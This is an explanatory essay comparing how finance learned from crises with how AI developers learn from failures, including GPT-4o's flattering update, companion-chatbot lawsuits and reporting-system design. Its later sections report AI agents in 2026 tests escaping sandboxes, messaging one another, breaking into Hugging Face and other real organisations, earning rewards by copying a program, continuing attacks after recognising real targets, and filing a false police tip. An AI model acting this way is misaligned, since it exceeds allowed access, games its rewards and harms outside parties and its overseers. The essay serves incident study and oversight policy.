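When investors stopped buying company bonds in 1998, banks lent more and the wider economy kept growing. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed, took reassurance from this, and in *Lessons from the Global Crises* (1999) he compared banks and bond markets to spare tyres for each other. He was right about 1998, and his argument resembles Wildavsky's argument for resilience. But banks making up for bond markets once did not show that the two would never fail together. Congress's audit office warned in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators were still examining individual firms and markets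 and had failed to address the connections between industries.

### What reappeared in 2008

The 2008 crisis began with American mortgages, and nobody could have learned from LTCM's failure that house prices would fall. But Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the commission Congress set up blamed a combination of excessive borrowing, risky investments and lack of transparency. Regulators had seen all three in 1998. By one of the commission's measures, some large investment banks had borrowed so much by 2007 that they held $40 of assets for each dollar of capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets could have ruined them. The insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against mortgage losses through private derivatives and needed a government rescue when the losses arrived.

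*Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, points out that many firms had also repeated LTCM's error about diversification by underestimating how likely different markets were to fall together. Born served on the commission, so its criticism of derivatives policy was partly her own, but the CFTC's chairman at the time also testified that derivatives had "played a central role".

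There were more recent warnings too. Investment banks relied on repo loans, very short-term borrowing against securities, which lenders could refuse to renew. In 2007 such refusals devastated several hedge funds and mortgage lenders, and in March 2008 Bear Stearns suffered the same kind of run. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, regulators and people in the market then better understood how risky the securities behind these loans had become. But Lehman Brothers failed six months later, which was too soon for a bank to replace most of its short-term borrowing, especially when others were trying to do the same.

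### Why calm and rescues can raise the danger

In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity lead borrowers to take more risk. At first, companies borrow only what their income can repay. Later they borrow so much that their income covers only the interest, and they have to keep renewing the loans. Eventually some can't pay even the interest unless their assets rise in price.

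A fund can become more dangerous in this way while following a rule that looks cautious. Suppose it limits its borrowing so that a repeat of the worst fall in its assets' prices in the past ten years would cost it no more than half its capital. If that fall was 10%, the fund can hold $5 of assets for each dollar of capital. If the worst fall over the next ten years is 4%, the same rule then allows $12.50. Another 10% fall would now cost the fund $1.25 for each dollar of capital and bankrupt it, although it would have survived the same fall ten years earlier.

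Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov called a similar result the volatility paradox in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, smaller everyday risks encourage more borrowing, so a rare crisis can be just as severe or worse. *Learning from History* (2018), by Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, provides some historical evidence for this. Across 60 countries and up to 211 years, unusually small price swings tended to come before a build-up of credit, which made a banking crisis more likely. But banking crises are rare even in that much data, and other things that accompany a boom could explain part of the link.

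Rescues can weaken caution because lenders charge less when they expect somebody else to bear the loss. Suppose a lender thinks a fund has a 2% chance of defaulting each year and that a default would cost half of the loan. The lender must charge an extra 1% a year to cover this risk. If it expects a rescue in four defaults out of five, it needs to charge only an extra 0.2%, and the fund will probably borrow more at the lower rate.

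LTCM's rescue was a fairly mild case, since the fund's owners lost most of their money and its lenders paid for the rescue themselves. But Harvey Miller, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save Lehman because the Fed had helped rescue LTCM. This is one lawyer's account of what the funds believed, so it shows little about how much extra risk they took. Letting Lehman fail did not solve the problem either, because the panic then became so severe that governments had to rescue many other firms.

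Not everyone was reassured. Stanley O'Neal, then Merrill Lynch's chief financial officer, told the commission that the experience was "indelible" and that a longer panic in 1998 would have irreparably harmed his firm. He later became chief executive and oversaw a huge expansion into mortgage securities. He left in 2007 after large losses, and Merrill had to sell itself to Bank of America the next year. Evidently, people can remember a lesson and still not act on it when competitors are making money.

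### How similar firms bring one another down

A firm with $100 of assets and $4 of its own capital has a ratio of 25 to 1. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the firm has $99 of assets and only $3 of capital. To return to its original ratio, it can hold only $75 of assets, so it has to sell $24 worth, about a quarter of what it owns.

When a small firm has to sell assets, other investors buy them. But if most potential buyers own the same assets and have borrowed as much, they also need to sell. Prices fall again, and each firm has to sell more. Portfolio insurance had a similar effect in 1987. LTCM owned assets in many countries, but nearly all its bets were that price gaps would narrow, so the bets failed together.

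Each firm can behave sensibly and still add to the danger. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets observed that a firm has a reason to limit its risks to protect its own capital, but not to protect other firms. Someone who investigated only that firm's small losses might therefore find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from what the other firms own, which may not appear in the first firm's records.

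### Silicon Valley Bank and the fading of reform

After 2008 Congress imposed much stricter rules on banks. In 2018 it relaxed some of them, raising the asset threshold at which the Fed's stricter standards automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Fed and other regulators relaxed their own rules the following year, in some respects further than the law required, according to bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

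Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The government then protected all deposits at this bank and at Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. It did not protect shareholders, but large depositors at other banks had a new reason to expect a rescue.

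The Federal Reserve (2023) listed four causes of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank's managers failed to control its risks, supervisors missed how vulnerable it was, and they acted too slowly on the problems they did find. The fourth cause was the lighter rules and the change in how supervisors worked. But according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented" the failure, although they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

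Others put less of the blame on the rules. The Fed's inspector general faulted them only for the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023). In September 2026 the Fed published the first findings of an outside review by Starling Trust Sciences. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the review attributes the failure partly to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and to unclear responsibility for decisions, but not to deregulation. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, replies that the Fed board's own decisions made the failure possible.

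These explanations are partly compatible. Hardly any bank could have paid out $42 billion in a day and carried on as normal, so stricter rules would not have helped much once the run began. They might have helped earlier by making the bank hold more cash or forcing supervisors to examine it more closely as it grew. But supervisors already knew about some of the problems and did not insist that the bank fix them, and no rule change would have solved that. Loosening the rules probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

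More than three years later, people are still arguing about the bank, even though official investigators could examine its accounts and correspondence. Investigators of an AI failure will often have less evidence.

### When a few large losses outweigh the rest

Someone who studies only small failures could be right about almost all of them and still badly underestimate the total damage. How badly depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Researchers often describe this with a Pareto law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

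(m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and a is the exponent. When a is 3, losses at least twice as large are eight times rarer. When a is 1.16, they are only about 2.2 times rarer, and statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed.

If a is greater than 1, the largest fraction p of events accounts for this share of all losses:

p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula follows from the Pareto law, under which the average loss above any cut-off is a fixed multiple of that cut-off. The cut-off for the largest fraction p of losses is p^(−1/a) times the smallest loss, so the losses above it average p^(−1/a) times the overall average. Multiplying this ratio by p, the fraction of events in that group, gives the group's share of total losses. The table assumes that the smallest loss is $1,000.

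| | a = 3 | a = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all losses from the largest 1% of events | 5% | 53% |
| Median loss | $1,260 | $1,820 |
| Average loss | $1,500 | $7,250 |
| Average of the smallest 99% | $1,440 | $3,440 |
| Loss exceeded once in 10,000 events | $21,500 | $2.8 million |

When a is 3, an investigator who never saw the largest 1% of losses would underestimate the average loss by only about 4%. When a is 1.16, they would underestimate it by more than half. The median losses in the two cases are not very different, so the investigator can learn little from a typical small failure about which case they are in.

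An investigator can learn more from many small failures together, by estimating a from how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With 100 recorded losses and a true exponent of 1.16, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.23 either way. That range includes values below 1, for which the theoretical average is infinite and the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as more come in. With 10,000 losses, the margin shrinks to about 0.02. This is a good reason to collect many reports of small failures, but the estimate applies to large losses only if they follow the same law as small ones. When firms start selling because other firms are selling, or one faulty update reaches every customer, as CrowdStrike's did, the largest losses can be far worse than one would expect from the small ones.

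Real exponents vary widely. Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and colleagues found an exponent of about 3 for large price movements in US shares (*Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, 1998). Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach (*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, 2010). Nobody has a trustworthy figure for AI. Harm from invented court cases probably has a fairly thin tail, since a court can fine only a limited number of lawyers for one brief, but damage from AI-assisted hacking may be distributed more like losses from data breaches.

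### What carries over to AI

People can come to rely on AI the way investors come to rely on borrowing. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 tasks, and its users catch 900 of the errors by checking its work. A better model makes only 100 errors, so the users stop checking. In both cases 100 errors get through, but the users no longer have 900 caught errors to learn from. They may also give the better model more important work, where the same number of errors would do more harm.

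Many organisations also depend on a few suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms were using AI, and the three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions. If several banks use the same model to judge borrowers, they may all underestimate the same risk. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the world's largest economies, raised both concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

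AI might also make some crises less likely. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models as the traders. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, although the researchers could get them to follow the crowd by telling them to maximise profit. Still, traders who ignore one another can make the same mistake if they all use the same model.

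There is little public evidence of how often AI has disturbed markets. On 5 August 2024 Japan's main share index fell by more than 12%, then recovered most of the loss the next day. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) cites Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, who suggested that AI-driven trading may have influenced the sell-off. Other explanations centre on investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen and had to sell when the yen rose, much like the indebted firm above. Gupta and colleagues could not find this event or several other trading failures in public databases of AI incidents. Firms report such failures confidentially to regulators, who rarely publish them.

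Gupta and colleagues propose that regulators share a database of reports on AI-driven trades that move a price by more than 5% or push trading volume more than 20% away from its recent average. The database would leave out dates and times to protect business secrets. That would make firms more willing to accept it, but anyone looking for common-cause failures would be unable to tell whether ten failures happened on one afternoon or over ten years. The thresholds would also exclude most small failures. The researchers tested the design only on 2,999 synthetic incidents, so we don't yet know what regulators could learn from real ones.

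The comparison with finance is weaker for everyday AI errors. When one bank sells its bonds, other banks' bonds lose value, but one person's wrong visa advice does not make anyone else's advice worse. Errors could spread among AI agents that trade with one another or react to one another's work, though most chatbots do neither. The remedies also differ. A central bank can create money and lend it within hours, and after the panic of 1907 the economy recovered in little more than a year. Nobody can replace a stolen medical record or quickly restore a power grid's damaged equipment.

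Rescues may yet have a counterpart in AI. If thousands of hospitals and banks came to depend on one model, a regulator that found a dangerous fault in it might be afraid to order a shutdown, just as the Fed was afraid to let LTCM default. The model's maker and its customers would know this, and the customers would have less reason to pay for a backup.

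## What have AI failures changed so far?

Stock exchanges were able to improve their circuit breakers because they had a precise record of every trade. The best-known public record of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, depends mostly on news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise. The previous edition reported a similar rise from 2023 to 2024.

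These totals show that editors recorded more incidents, but not necessarily that AI became more harmful. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October. If AI use in general doubled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per user fell by about 22%. The database also misses many incidents. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Charlotin logged more court filings with invented material than the database recorded AI failures of all kinds in 2025.

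The database's founder began work on it in 2018 and hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but they mostly haven't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a frank written account of a harm would help a plaintiff's lawyer. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports instead, without calling them incidents. Their private records are probably much better than the public one, but other companies can't learn from them.

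Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. They used the database to study who responds after a harm. Of 962 incidents, only 48 (5%) had an official public response from an organisation that had allegedly built or used the system. Many incidents drew few formal responses or none even when a large technology company had both built and run the system, so that it was clear whose system had failed. The strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do.

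Companies can correct faults without announcing it, so they may have corrected many more than 5% of them. Following a few failures closely is a more useful way to find out what AI failures have changed.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

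The conditions for learning from this failure were unusually good. Millions of people got the same update in the same week and compared screenshots, so the flattery was easy to notice and its timing made it easy to trace to the update. OpenAI could also reverse the update on its own servers, without users having to install anything.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which may have weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the new version. Randomised comparisons like that trial can reveal scattered harms, but this one measured whether people liked the answers, and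 people tend to like flattery. OpenAI said that it would test for flattery in future and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

Researchers had described the cause in print eighteen months before the faulty update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found flattery in five leading AI assistants and showed that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of flattery, but the milder kind, which nobody was posting screenshots of, remained.

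In the case of GPT-4o, market pressure worked partly against the correction. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing its warmth that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Companion chatbots and young users

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o could not help anyone that version had already harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents found months of conversations in which, they allege, ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

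The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had filed a similar lawsuit in October 2024 against Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities. Setzer had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of its characters. The company added warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. More families sued. In November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother's lawsuit, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families.

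In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Among so many young people, some would have died by suicide even if the chatbots had no effect, just as some Vioxx patients would have had heart attacks anyway. The parents suspected the chatbot because they could read the conversations, whereas a drug leaves no transcript. But the transcripts don't show what the teenagers would have done without the chatbot, and because the families settled, no court decided that question in their cases.

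OpenAI has shown that a company can look for such cases without waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said that a new version of its model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less likely to harm themselves, because they don't compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

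The lawsuits did bring about change. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. But families usually sue only after something terrible has happened, and no lawyer would want the case of a teenager who slept badly and lost friends because of a chatbot. Short's complaint about Wildavsky fully applies here, because the people whose harm led to the changes did not benefit from them.

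Lawsuits can also make it harder to learn from the next failure. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other cases awaited the outcome. McGregor cites this verdict, the Character.AI settlement and the growing number of suits against OpenAI as reasons companies hesitate to record harms. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to make their chatbots safer, but also a reason not to record how the chatbots fail.

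### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, working as agents, could hack, and it had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately and offline. But agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and looked for answers to the test on other companies' computers, as OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings and of its staff's responses in a longer technical report.

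| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage are unaware of how important this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal service until it fails, and investigators find that they had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, cancels the agents' credentials and blocks the weaknesses it knows about |
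| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages and using the internet again, a day after testing resumes | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Another alert reports unusual activity | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, makes the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and announces it on 21 July |

The events of May and June were precursors, because the agents later did the same things on a larger scale. People at OpenAI had seen these events, so failing to notice was only part of the problem. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were passing messages to one another and using the same service to move around the network. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so this may have looked like a test going well. Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know the messages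 existed, or at least did not see why they mattered.

The repair in early July resembled AECL's change to a switch on the Therac-25 in Hamilton. The July repair closed the openings that engineers had found and accidentally erased the agents' messages, but it didn't address the models' tendency to look for other openings when they were stuck. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

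Leaving the early failures alone may also have made the later one more likely, because a model in training can get better at exploiting a fault that nobody has fixed. The model that did most of the damage had been in training while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet, and training rewarded some of this cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original and received a reward for succeeding.

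Identifying the attacker was also surprisingly hard. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own computers held the logs of the attack, but the company did not yet know that its models were the attackers.

The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but they did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to play down such events. But Hugging Face had already gone public by then, so OpenAI could hardly have called the incident trivial.

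OpenAI responded by locking away the model most responsible and pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also built stronger barriers around its tests and began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

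OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the monitor would naturally detect it. Staff had also already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

A new rule about alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm on 27 June was real, so the rule would have stopped the test if OpenAI had put the alert in that category. Like an error budget, the rule sets out in advance what people have to do, so someone on call at the weekend does not have to decide whether a strange result is worth delaying the work.

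OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on the same day. In the shorter account, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a mistake. In the technical report, it wrote that they "could have", which admits only that things might have gone differently. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the discussion site *LessWrong*, calls this difference important. It also calls it baffling that staff saw agents messaging one another and did not act. The difference in wording may just be careless editing, but OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully because Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week.

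### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

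The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months before anyone looked at it. Records of close passes near Washington's airport had also sat unexamined in the FAA's database. Unlike the FAA, Anthropic looked before a disaster, but only because another company had just had an embarrassing failure.

Even then, the first search was incomplete. In August Anthropic discovered that it had left out some test runs, and among them was a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. If it had caught only half of such incidents, the chance of finding all four would have been about 6%:

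0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

That is fairly good evidence that the search worked, at least for incidents like the ones it was designed to find. It could still have missed an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to the set-up. Its instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. A model that believes it is in a simulation may reasonably attack whatever it finds. But in all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be carrying out a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models did stop when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic finds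 this somewhat encouraging but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed the models' alignment as well as its own security. The change matters because the two causes need different repairs. Disconnecting a test from the internet prevents the same accident in that test, but a customer's agent has to be connected, so the only protection may be the model's own behaviour and any monitoring. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

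Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what its testers allowed and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

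Nine in 43 is about 21%, whereas Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, while most of the runs Anthropic searched probably could not reach the internet. A very low rate of trouble across many tests is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do once it has the opportunity. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

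### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI began stopping its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, pretending to be someone who might have seen a person matching the description, although the page contained no description.

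Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found the tip in the site's records, where it had ended up as spam and had not reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

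The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effect on the outside world was minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

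That seems right about the harm, but the false tip is one of the year's most informative tests of whether people can notice scattered failures. The police had the evidence in their own records but could not have known that a machine had invented the tip, since such tips look like a crank's. If it had been a little more convincing, a detective might have spent a day on it, found nothing and moved on. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to a model, and doing so took weeks even though Anthropic had run the test on its own computers and had a full record of what the model did.

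The cause was partly an omission of the kind that Leveson and Turner blame for most computer-related accidents. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. That instruction would have prevented this tip, but nobody can list everything an agent should not do on a random web page.

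Anthropic thinks that most of the cases also involve what it calls persistence: when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI independently names persistence on impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face incident. So a model that fiddles with a restriction on a web page and a swarm of agents that breaks into a company may share a cause, although the first is a nuisance and the second would be a crime if a person did it. This resembles the link between the close passes and the collision over the Potomac much more closely than anything found in the invented court cases. Developers can also measure persistence while the consequences are still small, for example by counting how often a model keeps going when it should give up.

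Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

### Two readings of 2026

On an optimistic reading, trial and error worked. No one is known to have been hurt in the break-ins, and they changed how at least two leading developers and a government institute test models. The lesson also spread quickly between competitors. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, whereas drug regulators often never withdrew drugs that other countries had withdrawn. OpenAI delayed profitable work to make repairs. Both companies made these incidents public, contrary to any prediction in 2025 that they would hide them or quietly patch them and carry on.

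On the pessimistic reading, the companies were lucky. OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving in May and received an alert in June. Anthropic had kept a record of a break-in since January. With expert staff, complete logs and tests designed to reveal dangerous abilities, these companies were the best placed in the industry to spot a precursor, but they missed it or let it pass. Anthropic began its search only because of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a firm that noticed nothing, like the two that Anthropic reached, the rest of 2026 might have seemed much quieter without being any safer.

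Both readings fit the dates, because they describe different stages of learning. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, then a day or two to begin containing it and tell the public. Anthropic took up to seven months to find its break-ins, but it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of them. Both stages took only days for the flattering update, because millions of users noticed the problem. In each case, the company acted fast once it accepted that it had a problem.

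Character.AI is the exception, because it knew about Setzer's death by October 2024 and took another 13 months to end open-ended conversations for teenagers. It was disputed whether the chatbot had caused the death, and the remedy meant turning customers away. A laboratory can disconnect a test from the internet without losing users, so the quick corrections in the summer of 2026 may be weak evidence of how a company would respond if the fault lay in its most popular product.

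It is too early to know whether the new precautions work. The false tip came before OpenAI's announcement, so it does not count against them, and a few quiet months would not be evidence that they work. A better test will be whether the person on call stops the run the next time an agent does something slightly odd, even on a Saturday. That would show that OpenAI had learned from what it missed on 27 June, though the public may never hear of it.

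All the break-ins happened in tests, where developers keep full transcripts and know roughly what the model was supposed to do. That is why Anthropic could go back to January and find an incident that its victim might never have reported. Companies may also have logs of ordinary conversations from January, including some in which a chatbot gave the wrong visa deadline. Those mistakes are harder to find, because a computer can search for signs of a break-in, such as an unfamiliar web address, but someone would have to know the right deadline to spot a wrong one.

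## What reporting and investigation AI would need

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their 2026 break-ins in their own files, and they largely decided when to tell anyone. Airlines and drug companies have not had that choice for decades. On the third view of trial and error, between Wildavsky's confidence and Bostrom's pessimism, failures make a technology safer only if people collect them, explain them and act on the explanations. On this view, AI has plenty of failures to learn from but mostly lacks the institutions to do this.

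Aviation built such an institution after a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that approach. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national scheme for reporting close calls, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. It still runs the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

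Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices its designers must make. The table shows these choices for ASRS and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

| Design choice | ASRS | SB 53 |
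|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, to NASA | AI developers and the public, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the danger went | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
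| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open to the state |
| What happens next | NASA issues warnings and publishes reports without names | The state publishes a yearly summary and can seek fines |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a pilot who expects a fine will not write a candid report. They suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two. Aviation has separate systems, with the FAA punishing pilots and NASA collecting their reports.

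### Detecting failures

A single group of reporters rarely sees everything. According to Wei and Heim, most reports of wildlife hitting aircraft reach the FAA through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. Pesticides can harm people far from the farm, and the United States collects reports about them from farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals and state governments, among others.

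AI has the beginnings of a reporting and investigation system. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and California lets members of the public report serious incidents. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten voluntary practices to developers. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies advise developers to monitor their agents, test the monitors and accept reports from outsiders.

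Detection is still poor even inside frontier AI companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because there are too many records for people to read. The federal agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

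An AI that gives someone a wrong visa deadline doesn't cross a boundary that a monitor can watch, as an escaping agent does. The person who receives the deadline also has no reason to report it.

Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA warns against using them to measure how often something happens. It cannot verify most of them, nobody reports an uneventful flight, and pilots have the strongest reason to report a mistake when they think the FAA has noticed it. A rise in reports may also reflect publicity, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx.

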